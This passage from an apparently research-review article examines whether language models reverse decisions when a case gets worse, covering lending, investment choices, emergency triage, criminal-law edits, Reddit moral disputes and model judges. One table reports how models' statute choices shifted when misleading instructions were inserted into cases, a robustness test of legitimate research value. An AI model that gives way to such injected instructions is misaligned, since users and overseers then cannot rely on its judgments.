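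Agarwal and colleagues describe an earlier study of GPT-4 Turbo by Bowen and colleagues, who turned 1,000 real mortgage records into 6,000 applications by varying race and credit score. These include the pairs needed for a case-by-case test, which differ only in credit score, but the finding that Agarwal and colleagues report is about racial disparities.

### Predictions for individual loans

An older study, Yang's *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2024), tested predictions about individual loans instead of approvals. Yang told GPT-3.5 how a loan from the online platform LendingClub had turned out and asked what would have happened at a different interest rate. Because a higher rate makes a loan harder to repay, the model should predict that a borrower who defaulted would also have defaulted at any higher rate, and that one who repaid would also have repaid at any lower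 rate. Yang found the model's answers logically coherent and concluded that it understood how the interest rate affects the outcome.

Coherent explanations are weaker evidence of monotonicity than a count of the predictions that move the wrong way. This count should separate repaid loans from defaulted ones, because a model that always predicted repayment would pass every check on the repaid loans and fail every check on the others. In a separate task, GPT-3.5 predicted how loans would turn out at their original rates. When told to act as the borrower, it almost always predicted repayment, expecting 1.7% of loans to default when 12.3% did. When told to act as a credit expert with the same information, it predicted that 36.1% would default. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a wrong prediction about repayment is not the same as a wrong decision to lend.

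Testers running such checks must choose the facts carefully, because lenders themselves allow exceptions. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) says that a higher income usually makes someone more creditworthy, but that a very high one may come with unstable self-employment, which can lower the chance of repayment. More open loans normally mean more risk, but according to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), credit scorers commonly make an exception for people with none. Someone with no loans may have no record of repaying any. A tester can avoid both exceptions by comparing ordinary incomes, stating that the job is the same, and starting from at least one open loan.

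### Twelve models and the better investment

The strongest evidence against frequent reversals comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), which measured monotonicity directly in choices between investments. All twelve models tested got a perfect score, and the paper concludes that they "uniformly respect stochastic dominance".

Two lotteries make the earlier definition of stochastic dominance concrete. Lottery A pays 100 dollars with a probability of 50%, and lottery B pays the same prize with a probability of 60%. Otherwise both pay nothing. B stochastically dominates A because, for every amount x,

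P(B pays at least x) ≥ P(A pays at least x)

and for some amounts the probability is strictly higher. Anyone who wants more money should choose B, whether they enjoy risk or avoid it.

The experiment tested a property that Buchanan and Foster call mean-risk dominance, which does not always imply stochastic dominance. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. One option counted as better than another if it had a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation. By this test, 80 dollars for certain is better than a coin toss for 150 dollars or nothing, because it has a higher average (80 against 75) and no risk. But only the coin toss offers any chance of 150 dollars, and Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that someone who likes risk could rationally prefer the riskier option.

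Their conclusion therefore goes slightly beyond what they tested. This matters less for these models, because all twelve were risk-averse when a higher return came with more risk. If returns follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), every risk-averse investor should prefer an option with a higher average return and a lower standard deviation.

The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and seven with downloadable weights. None reasoned before answering, and each had to reply with the single letter A or B. For each pair, the monotonicity score was 1 if the better option had the higher probability and 0 otherwise. Buchanan and Foster read the probabilities directly from the downloadable models and estimated those of the OpenAI and Anthropic models from 20 runs per prompt. The average score was 1.000 for every model, and it was the same when the researchers tried two other wordings on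 the downloadable models.

They presented every pair twice, with the options in opposite positions. If Δu is the log-odds of choosing A over B in the first presentation and Δu* is the log-odds of A over B after the swap, the corrected preference is

Δz = ½(Δu − Δu*)

Using both orders cancels out a constant bias towards the first option. This correction could have hidden wrong choices that occurred in only one order, but a further check makes that unlikely. On 1,260 pairs with a clearly better option, the seven downloadable models chose that option in both orders every time.

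Position mattered much more when neither option was clearly better. It decided 14% of choices between a higher return and a lower risk, and 42% of choices between options that should have been about equally attractive. Preferences were also stronger in the clear cases, averaging 6.1 units of log-odds (odds of about 450 to 1), compared with 1.8 units (about 6 to 1) for the near-ties. Adding a third investment that was worse than both others changed the odds between the original two, although it should have made no difference.

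### Why investments may be easier than applications

Part of the difference between the investment and resume results comes from the scoring. Buchanan and Foster required the models to choose, while most of the errors Castleman and colleagues counted were abstentions. If only choices of the worse option count as errors, the error rates are 0% for investments and about 2% or less for eight of the nine resume models. The investment score also compares probabilities, so a model that picks the worse investment in one run out of 20 still gets a perfect score, while the same mistake on a resume counts as an error.

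The investments were also simpler to compare. Each was described by a return and a standard deviation, and both numbers favoured the same option. The returns differed by at least one percentage point and the standard deviations by at least five. With resumes, a model has to find the difference in a page of text and judge whether it matters for the job. Castleman and colleagues' results support this explanation, because accuracy rose with the number of differing qualifications. Accuracy was also slightly higher when the difference was an educational credential (85%) than when it was a soft skill such as curiosity (81%), which is harder to verify.

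Textbooks contain many problems about risk and return, so the models may have learned this comparison in training. They also answered without reasoning, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for models that reason first. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their thinking before choosing, the bias towards one position became stronger in all four.

The most important difference from the bail test is that both investments were in the same prompt. A model can pick the better one by comparing two pairs of numbers, without any consistent standard for what makes an investment acceptable. A researcher could test for such a standard by showing one investment at a time and asking whether to buy it, YES or NO. If reversals appeared, the side-by-side format would explain much of the perfect score. If none appeared, the score would more likely be due to how simple the facts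 were, and the next step would be to describe the same investments in a page of prose.

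## Tests in medicine, law and moral judgement

Cases in medicine, law and everyday morals are usually written in prose, so a model has to find the facts that matter before it can weigh them. In 2026 several teams altered such cases and recorded how models' answers changed. Most were looking for bias, instability or a failure to use evidence rather than for reversals. An answer counts as a reversal only if it changes in the wrong direction, not if it changes when it should stay the same or stays the same when it should change.

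### The Emergency Severity Index

Most emergency departments in the United States rank arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, set it out as four steps:

| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the patient need immediate life-saving treatment? | If yes, level 1 |
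| B | Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient confused, lethargic or in severe pain or distress? | If yes, level 2 |
| C | How many types of resource, such as laboratory tests, scans or a drip, will the patient need? | None, level 5; one, level 4; two or more, go to step D |
| D | Are any vital signs in the danger zone? | If yes, level 2; if no, level 3 |

For an adult, the danger zone is a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. Blood and urine tests together count as one type of resource, each kind of scan counts as a separate type, and prescriptions don't count.

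In triage, a reversal means that the patient's condition gets worse and the model assigns a less urgent level. Steps A, B and D suit a test for this. If an adult's oxygen saturation falls from 95% to 90% and nothing else changes, the level should never become less urgent. Step C is riskier because an extra symptom can make diagnostic tests unnecessary. A patient with pain in one side may need a urine test and a scan, which means level 3. If the tester adds a typical shingles rash over the painful area, a nurse may expect the patient to need only a prescription, and the less urgent level 5 would then be correct.

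### Details that should leave the level alone

In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) added one sentence at a time to the descriptions of 220 real emergency visits and asked GPT-4o mini for the ESI level. The sentences covered 32 subjects, such as insurance, housing and means of transport, and Zhang chose them because they should not affect urgency. Each subject had a positive and a negative version. For insurance, the patient either had comprehensive private cover or was uninsured and had put off care because of the cost. Zhang compared the level for each version with the level for the same visit without an added sentence.

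The average level differed significantly between the positive and negative versions for 24 of the 32 subjects. At a 5% error rate, chance would produce only one or two such differences. For some subjects, both sentences moved the average level in the same direction, so at least one had the opposite of its intended effect.

Zhang meant both sentences to be irrelevant, so neither should have changed the level, and the result only looks like a reversal. Zhang concludes that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. A simpler possibility is that any extra sentence at the start of the description shifts the level. A neutral sentence or a paraphrase baseline would have separated the two explanations, but Zhang used neither. Zhang also reports no repeated runs, though random variation should mostly cancel out in an average over 220 visits.

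Some of the sentences may matter after all. One says that the patient left hospital within the past two weeks, and another says that the patient is afraid of a partner. A nurse could reasonably see either patient sooner. For most of the other subjects, the result is a failure of invariance, because the level changed when it should have stayed the same.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found a larger effect of this kind in ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool from OpenAI. They wrote 60 cases and ran each under 16 conditions. In some versions, according to heise online's *ChatGPT Health*, the patient mentioned that friends didn't find the symptoms worrying. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a less urgent recommendation by 11.7, which would raise a 10% chance to 57%. This is an overreaction rather than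 a reversal, because a friend's reassurance can only make a case look milder and the advice did become less urgent. The tool also under-triaged 52% of true emergencies, but that figure measures wrong answers, not reversals.

According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), ChatGPT offered crisis help inconsistently when users described suicidal thoughts. Testers could check for reversals with pairs of messages in which the second adds a specific plan. If the model offers help in response to the first message, it should also offer it in response to the second.

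In *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi added a patient's race and sex to the start of 150 medical exam questions. Six models changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. The added text gave the patient's age as 45 whenever the question didn't open with an age, even if the patient was a newborn, so it sometimes changed the facts as well. The team had run each question ten times but did not compare the 20.3% with the variation between those runs, so the share of changes due to race and sex is unknown.

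The same team asked each model to find the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts worked. One success concerned a dose of heparin, a drug against blood clots, which depends on body weight:

60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units

In one dose calculation, the model doubled the patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, and the dose doubled from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Dose calculations would suit a test of monotonicity, because everyone can agree that a heavier patient needs at least as much. But when the model writes the edit itself, a failure may mean only that it chose a poor edit. In one failed attempt, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a patient with bowel disease from male to female, which had no bearing on the answer.

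### Evidence that arrives in stages

A triage nurse learns the facts over several minutes of conversation, so Srirag and colleagues gave models the conversation in stages. They used 425 conversations that language models had generated from real patient records and 50 that two clinicians had written. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, assigned an ESI level after the first four turns, which cover the patient's main reason for coming, and again after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns.

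The team scored the answers with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises an error by the square of its size:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of patients at true level i whom the model put at level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mistaking level 1 for level 5 counts 16 times as much as mistaking it for level 2.

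When given the complete written record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. When given conversations instead, every model did worse at every stage, and scores did not improve significantly in the later turns. Deleting the opening turns lowered scores through to the end of the conversation, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. The models had settled on a level once they knew the chief complaint. Turning on reasoning did not help most models.

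Three emergency clinicians, who could wait for more information before deciding, scored 0.89, 0.93 and 0.94 on 50 of the same conversations. The best model under the same rules, the larger Gemma 4, scored 0.30, and most models decided earlier than the clinicians. The clinicians' scores also show that the conversations contained the necessary facts.

The models did detect some of those facts. When asked, Claude and GPT agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs in each generated conversation with a level 1 patient, excluding the opening turns. Yet the four models whose probabilities the team could read assigned a lower probability to the true level as the conversation went on. Its surprisal, −ln p, rose by between 0.74 and 1.82 on average, which corresponds to dividing the probability by roughly 2 to 6.

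That last result comes closest to a reversal but does not establish one. Surprisal measures how far the model is from the correct answer, not whether a worsening fact led it to rate the patient as less urgent. A model that became more confident in its wrong first answer would produce the same figures. Each stage also adds several facts at once, some alarming and some reassuring, so it is unclear which way the level should have moved. The experiment does show wrong answers and too little change in them between stages. Such errors can be dangerous without being reversals, as when a model puts a patient at level 2 and stays there while signs of a level 1 emergency accumulate.

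A simpler experiment does have a known direction for every new fact. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters one coin flip at a time and read the probability they gave to heads on the next flip. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the correct probability after t flips with h heads is

(1 + h) / (2 + t)

After six heads in ten flips, the estimated chance of heads is 58%. Another head raises it to 62%, and a tail lowers it to 54%. The models usually moved in the direction the evidence implied, but the smaller ones moved too little and the larger ones often moved too far. This is mild evidence against frequent reversals when the facts are very simple, though a model's estimate can move the right way overall across 100 flips and still move the wrong way after some of them. In the triage part of the same work,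 patients described a fixed condition in different styles, such as exaggerating or playing down their symptoms, so it tests whether the models' answers stay the same when only the description changes.

### Edits that should and should not change a judgment

Legal rules state which facts matter, which makes it easier to say how an answer should respond to an edit. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, divide edits to a criminal case into two classes. If x is the case, τ the edit and f the model, an irrelevant edit requires

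f(τ(x)) = f(x)

and a relevant one requires f(τ(x)) to equal the new correct answer. Irrelevant edits include changing the defendant's gender or wealth, rewording the facts, and adding a reference to a law that doesn't apply. Relevant edits change something the law depends on, such as the amount stolen, the severity of an injury, whether the act was intentional, or whether the defendant surrendered.

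The team built 8,000 pairs of short cases under Chinese criminal law, labelled with the statutes that apply before and after the edit. It also built a system called LexGuard around GPT-5.2. One copy of the model reads the case as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer, and each lists the facts and proposes statutes. Z3, the solver that Sharma and Wehrheim used to search for reversals, then checks the facts against a formal version of each statute and rejects any statute whose conditions they don't meet.

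LexGuard handles severity by adjusting the range of permitted sentences. Suppose a clause allows between L and U months in prison. Each aggravating factor g raises the minimum and each mitigating factor m lowers the maximum:

L′ = L + Σ Δ_g  and  U′ = U − Σ Δ_m

If the range is 0 to 36 months and an aggravating factor adds 12 months to the minimum, the new range is 12 to 36 months. If the adjusted minimum exceeds the maximum, the solver rejects that reading of the law. Within one clause, an aggravating factor cannot lower either end of the range.

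This does not make the sentence itself monotone. LexGuard could impose 30 months in the original case and 20 months after the aggravating factor is added, and the solver would accept both because each lies within its range. A rule that always chose the middle of the range would prevent this drop, because the middle rises from 18 to 24 months. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the language model extracted the other facts identically from both versions.

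Chen, Cai and colleagues compared LexGuard with GPT-5.2 alone and with GPT-5.2 given worked examples:

| Result | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with examples | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right statutes after a relevant edit | 69% | 74% | 77% |
| Exactly the right choice among similar statutes | 59% | 63% | 89% |
| Same statutes after someone adds misleading instructions | 6% | 7% | 26% |

GPT-5.2 alone failed to name exactly the right statutes after about three in ten relevant edits. Worked examples produced more than half of LexGuard's gain on that measure, so the solver helped most clearly in separating similar offences, such as theft and fraud. Every system performed poorly when given misleading instructions. Some of the changes in their answers may be ordinary variation, because real cases often involve four or five statutes and the team reports no repeated runs without those instructions.

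None of these figures counts reversals, because the scores compare lists of statutes, and a wrong list can be too harsh, too lenient or neither. Some pairs also couldn't be used to count them, because they combine several edits. The edited version of one bribery case adds an intermediary, a corrupt benefit and a voluntary surrender. The surrender favours the defendant but the corrupt benefit does not, so the partial order does not rank the two versions.

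### Nearly 30,000 altered disputes

No statute determines who is right in a dispute between friends or relatives, but researchers can still see which way a verdict moves when the details change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote up to 11 altered versions of each post, nearly 30,000 in all. Four other models then decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

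Three of the alterations were harmless edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two retold the story from a different point of view. The other six added a remark for or against the narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original three times to measure the models' own variation, and used the majority verdict as the reference. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, and its last row gives the share of originals on which the three runs did not all agree.

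| Alteration | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| New point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Remark for or against the narrator | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| No change, three runs | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |

Harmless edits probably had a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they had no more effect than repetition. The comparison favours their conclusion because three runs have more chances to disagree among themselves than one new run has to disagree with their majority. If a verdict wavers between two answers, the new run disagrees with the majority only one-third to two-thirds as often as the three runs disagree among themselves. Repetition alone would then change about 3% to 5.5% of verdicts. For GPT-4.1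 it would change 1.3% to 2.6%, well below the 7.3% that changed after harmless edits.

Repetition alone can't explain why 24.3% of verdicts changed with a new point of view. However, the retold versions also had differently worded instructions and answer labels, and part of the change may come from the new instructions. On 100 unaltered disputes, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the answers, and moving the instructions to the system message, which sets a model's general behaviour, changed 22.5%. A test for reversals therefore has to keep the prompt fixed, and a rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

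The added remarks come closest to a test of monotonicity in this work, because they have an intended direction. Three were meant to make the narrator look worse: an expression of guilt, a report that friends disapproved, and an admission of having behaved this way before. Three were meant to help: a claim of innocence, a report that friends approved, and a statement that the other party had done this before. The counts below include only verdicts that changed from blaming the narrator to not blaming them, or the reverse.

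| Remark | Moved towards blaming the narrator | Moved away from blaming the narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Against the narrator | 1,931 | 601 |
| For the narrator | 1,404 | 938 |

Remarks against the narrator mostly worked as intended. The 601 verdicts that moved the wrong way were 1.7% of about 35,000 judgements, and many of them could be random variation. Remarks in the narrator's favour moved more verdicts the wrong way than the right way. A general drift towards blame is unlikely to explain this, because the harmless edits moved verdicts about equally in both directions.

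In one dispute, a man questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. The altered version replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong. Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

Whether this is an error depends on whether the remark helps or hurts the man's case. "I don't think I did anything wrong" adds no fact about the dispute, and a reader may take it as a sign that he hasn't considered his girlfriend's side. The remark may therefore make him less credible, whereas volunteering an old conviction can make a defendant more credible. The verdicts moved in the opposite direction from the one the researchers intended, but that doesn't necessarily mean they went against the facts. The remarks about past behaviour are easier to rank, because admitting to having done the same thing before should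 rarely count in a narrator's favour.

### Model judges that miss a change of substance

Developers increasingly have language models grade the work of other models. A grader should ignore a change of wording and respond to a change of substance, but most tests check only that it ignores the wording. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both. For a judge J, a text x and an edit T, they define

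S = P(J(x) = J(Tx)) for harmless edits

R = P(J(x) ≠ J(Tx)) for edits that change the substance

A good judge scores close to 1 on both S and R. Neither score is enough on its own, because a judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect S, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has a perfect R.

The task was to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose a trial supports the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults with arthritis." An edit to its scope could replace "adults with arthritis" with "adults", and an edit to its strength could delete "may". Three people judged every pair without knowing which sentence had been edited. The team kept the edits whose intended effect the majority confirmed, which left 246 substantive edits and 96 harmless ones.

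Seven judges, most of them small, fast models, graded the sentences. The team set a cut-off for each judge so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of substantive edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout worst, at 9.3%. All seven changed their verdicts more often when an edit altered a claim's scope (38.3% on average) than when it altered its strength (26.2%). Deleting a word such as "may" changed the verdict only 21.0% of the time.

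These results show that the judges changed their verdicts too rarely, but not how many of the changes were in the wrong direction, because R counts any change as a success. If a judge decides that an exaggerated claim is better supported than the modest original, its R goes up even though it has made a reversal. At these cut-offs, the judges changed their verdicts on at most 31.9% of the edits on average, so they cannot have reversed on more than that.

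### Which designs can detect a reversal

To support a claim about reversals, an experiment needs an edit with an agreed direction, a record of which way the answer moved, and enough repeats to rule out chance. The five main experiments meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Experiment | Edit with a known direction | Direction of movement reported | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | No, the added sentence should not matter | Yes, as an average | None reported |
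| Srirag and colleagues | No, each stage adds several facts | Only towards or away from the true level | Only to take a majority vote, in one variant |
| Chen, Cai and colleagues | For some pairs | No | None reported |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | For some of the added remarks | Yes | Three runs of each original |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues | Yes, confirmed by people | No | Repeat grading to check each judge's consistency |

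Van Nuenen and Sachdeva come closest. Their most useful edit adds an admission of past behaviour, which resembles the extra conviction in the bail experiment. They report that it changed 12.1% of verdicts and on balance increased the blame on the narrator, but they give the number of changes in each direction only for the three remarks against the narrator combined. Separate counts for this remark would show how often it cleared a narrator whom the model had blamed. They ran each altered version only once, so those cases would need repeating before anyone could call them reversals. The harmless edits could serve as the noise baseline, because adding a sentence about the weather changes about as much text as adding an admission.

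Chen, Chen and colleagues have better edits, because people confirmed the direction of each one, and they already have the judges' grades. They could test for reversals by counting how often the exaggerated sentence received the better grade. The legal pairs need more work, because a tester would have to select those with a single aggravating or mitigating edit, ask for a sentence in months for each version, and compare the results over repeated runs.

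## Why a worse fact can help: proposed causes and comparison with people

None of the experiments described so far isolated the cause of a reversal in a language model. A researcher would have to remove one possible cause at a time and see whether the reversal went away. There are at least five possible causes: a borderline case, a different line of reasoning, a tendency to defer, misread negation, and averaging. Each would produce a different pattern, so a tester who has confirmed a reversal could rule some of them out.

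### A borderline case tipped by the wording

Paraphrase tests by Yang, Levy and colleagues showed that a change of wording can alter a model's answer even when the facts stay the same. Suppose a third conviction lowers the log-odds of approval by 0.3, but in one file the word "three" happens to raise them by 0.5, for a net rise of 0.2. If the defendant started at −0.1 (a 47.5% chance of approval), the log-odds rise to 0.1 (52.5%), and at temperature 0 the model's one-word answer changes from NO to YES. The same rise would only move a defendant who started at −3 (about 5%) to −2.8 (about 6%), so the answer would still be NO and the defendant would stay in jail.

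On this account the model does count convictions against people, and the push in the wrong direction has nothing to do with crime.

A reversal that persists across many different wordings would count against this explanation, because accidental effects of wording should mostly cancel out. A reversal that moves the approval probability from 10% to 90% would also count against it, because a small effect cannot produce such a large change.

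### Reasoning that takes a different path

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the answer can depend on how that reasoning begins. The invented model, for example, refused bail when its reasoning began with the man's record and approved it when its reasoning began with his job. If an added conviction changes the opening, it can therefore change the answer.

This could have happened in the bail experiment, because GPT-3.5-turbo was prompted to consider several factors before deciding. But written reasoning isn't necessary for a reversal, since the small network and the decision tree that Christakis and colleagues trained on COMPAS data both showed reversals without it.

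A tester could check this explanation by reusing the model's reasoning about the man with two convictions. The tester changes the number to three, puts the reasoning after the worse file and lets the model finish. If the model now refuses bail, its earlier approval probably came from the particular reasoning it wrote that time. If it approves bail even after an argument for refusal, the approval probably has another cause. Where a provider doesn't let testers supply the reasoning, they may still be able to switch it off and ask for one-word answers. If the reversal remains, that counts against this explanation.

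### Deferring instead of refusing

A worse fact may lead a model to leave the decision to a human. For example, a model might refuse bail to a man charged with theft, but reply that only a judge should decide when the charge is robbery. This counts as a reversal, even though the model has not granted bail. Sending the most serious cases to a human can be a sensible policy.

Most of the inconsistencies in the bail data involved an "undecided" answer, so deferral is a likely candidate there. If serious records cause deferral, the inconsistent pairs should mostly combine NO for the better record with "undecided" for the worse one. Pairs that combine "undecided" for the better record with YES for the worse one would be evidence against this explanation, because the model deferred on the milder case. The published table does not separate these two kinds of pair, but anyone could count them from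 the data that Fluri and colleagues released.

Deferral cannot explain the ten strict reversals.

### Misread negation

Bad facts often contain the word "not". If a tester adds that a defendant did not complete a drug treatment programme and the model overlooks "not", the added fact seems to favour the defendant. The model can make the same mistake with its instructions. If it overlooks "not" in "do not release anyone with three or more convictions", the instruction becomes a reason to release a man with three convictions but gives no reason to release a man with two.

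Elkins and Chun (2026), in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, audited 16 models on 14 ethical dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford an operation that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with four statements: that he should rob the store, that he should not rob the store, that he should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store, and that he should not save her if it means he must rob the store. Each model responded to each statement 30 times at temperature 0.7.

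Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "he should not rob the store" as endorsing the robbery, and converted all the answers into rates of endorsing the action. Among four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, this rate rose from 24% when the wording was "should" to 77% when it was "should not". They concluded that the models often treat a prohibition as permission.

Converting the rates back into answers makes them easier to interpret. The table gives the share of "disagree" answers across all the dilemmas:

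| Statement | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 76% | 75% | 63% |
| Should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 69% | 68% | 61% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

For a model that handles "not" correctly, the first two rows should add up to about 100%. They add up to 109% for the US models and 84% for the Chinese models, so neither group is far off on average, though individual models may be. The total for the small open models is 153%, because they disagreed with each statement about three-quarters of the time.

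The models may have ignored "not", or they may have understood every word and leaned towards "disagree". Either would produce the same figures. There is some evidence that models can lean this way. *AMEL* (2026) found that a history of earlier judgements moved models towards "no" compared with a fresh start, even when half of those judgements had been "yes" (d = −0.33, or a third of a standard deviation). That experiment concerned long conversations, so it makes a lean towards "disagree" plausible but doesn't show that there was one in the audit.

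Elkins and Chun also interpret some results in a way that conflicts with their own measure. In another dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably holds both terrorists and civilians. The small open models endorsed firing 100% of the time in both simple versions, meaning they always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that the soldier should not. These answers are consistent, but Elkins and Chun describe the models as ignoring the negation.

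The audit also provides evidence on two of the other explanations. Its main score is the gap between a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four versions. For seven models, the average gap grew from 0.67 at temperature 0.7 to 0.80 at temperature 0. This would happen if some answers were close to the boundary, since temperature 0 can turn rates of 45% and 55% into 0% and 100%. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 0.23 with reasoning and 0.48 without, so reasoning can reduce inconsistency as well as create it.

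Model size also seems to affect how well a model handles negation. In *Negation*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) gave older open models a passage and two claims that differed only in a negation, so that exactly one of them followed from the passage. Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters gave the two claims opposite answers in 49% to 81% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and the version with 70 billion parameters did so in 79% to 95%. Gemini 3 Flash had no gap in Elkins and Chun's audit, so misread negation is a weaker explanation for the best recent models than for small ones.

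Rephrasing the fact without a negation can test whether negation causes the reversal. If "did not complete the programme" helps a defendant and "dropped out of the programme" hurts him, negation is the likely cause. A reversal that appears when "two prior convictions" becomes "three" is evidence against this explanation, unless the instructions contain a negation that applies to only one of the two files.

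### Averaging facts instead of adding them up

Averaging is the only one of the five explanations that comes with a large body of research on people. Give each bad fact a severity from 0 to 10, and take a defendant whose only bad fact is a violent assault, with a severity of 8. The sum and the average are both 8. A tester then adds an old fine for travelling without a ticket, with a severity of 2. The sum rises to 10, but the average falls:

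(8 + 2) / 2 = 5

A decision-maker who refuses bail whenever the average is above 6 would refuse it to the man when his record shows only the assault, but release him once the fine is added.

In general, if n facts have an average severity of m, adding a fact of severity x changes the average by

(x − m) / (n + 1)

Adding a fact lowers the average whenever that fact is milder than the average of the others, even if it is plainly bad. The drop is smaller when the file already contains many facts. With nine facts of severity 8, for example, adding the fine lowers the average only to 7.4.

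In work that began in the 1960s, the psychologist Norman Anderson described impressions of people as weighted averages, in which some facts count more than others. If the fine has a quarter of the assault's weight, the average is (8 + 0.25 × 2) / 1.25 = 6.8, and the decision is still a refusal. Weighting therefore makes reversals less common, but they can still happen.

If the model averages the severity of offences, the same fine should help the man with the assault and hurt a man whose only other offence has a severity of 1, because it raises the second man's average from 1 to 1.5. Averaging would be the wrong explanation if the fine made approval less likely for both men, or if adding a second violent assault helped as much as adding the fine.

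Averaging also explains the bail results poorly. Those files described every defendant with the same set of facts, so a third conviction made one fact worse without adding another, which could only raise the average severity. Averaging fits tests that append new text better, such as one where added complaints changed a network's classification of hotel reviews from negative to positive. It would produce this change if the new complaints were milder than the old ones, but nobody has checked whether they were.

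### Averaging in people

In psychology, the dilution effect occurs when weak or irrelevant information reduces the influence of strong information. Averaging would produce this effect because an irrelevant fact counts as a zero in the average. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2011) describes a 1994 furniture experiment by Yadav. People who saw an excellent bed alone rated the offer more highly than people who saw the same bed with a moderately good chest.

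Christopher Hsee reported a related result, the less-is-better effect, in 1998. In one experiment, people who saw a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces valued it more than other people valued a larger set, which contained the same 24, several more intact pieces and some broken ones. Averaging explains this well, since the broken pieces lower the average quality. Another of Hsee's examples needs a different explanation. People judged a 45-dollar scarf to be a more generous gift than a 55-dollar coat, presumably because 45 dollars is a lot for a scarf and 55 is little for a coat.

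Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 people and found the effect in all of them. The effects were 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations (d), compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. In two of the studies, people also judged both options together and tended to prefer the one with more. This preference was weaker than in Hsee's studies, and in one study it was too small to distinguish from zero.

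If models resembled people in this respect, they would show more reversals in tests that present one file at a time, such as the bail test, than in side-by-side tests, such as the investment test.

Weaver and colleagues wanted to know whether people who put an offer together expect others to average. In four of their experiments, one group chose what to include, and another group judged either the strong item alone or the strong item with a weaker one. The effect sizes below follow from the published means and standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size:

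| What people judged | Strong item alone | With the weaker item | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for an iPod and cover, with or without one free song | $242 | $177 | 0.67 |
| Price per night for a hotel with a 5-star pool, with or without a 3-star restaurant | $109 | $92 | 0.34 |
| Severity (1–7) of a $750 littering fine, with or without 2 hours of community service | 5.83 | 5.22 | 0.44 |
| Generosity (1–7) of a $1,750 scholarship, with or without $15 for books | 4.29 | 3.34 | 0.68 |

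The littering experiment comes closest to a criminal record, because both items, the fine and the community service, are bad. Each of the 112 students judged only one penalty, and those shown the fine alone rated it more severe than those shown the fine with community service. Of 29 government employees asked to choose a penalty that would discourage littering, 25 chose the fine with community service. The paradox is named for this gap between presenters and judges, which also appeared in the other three experiments.

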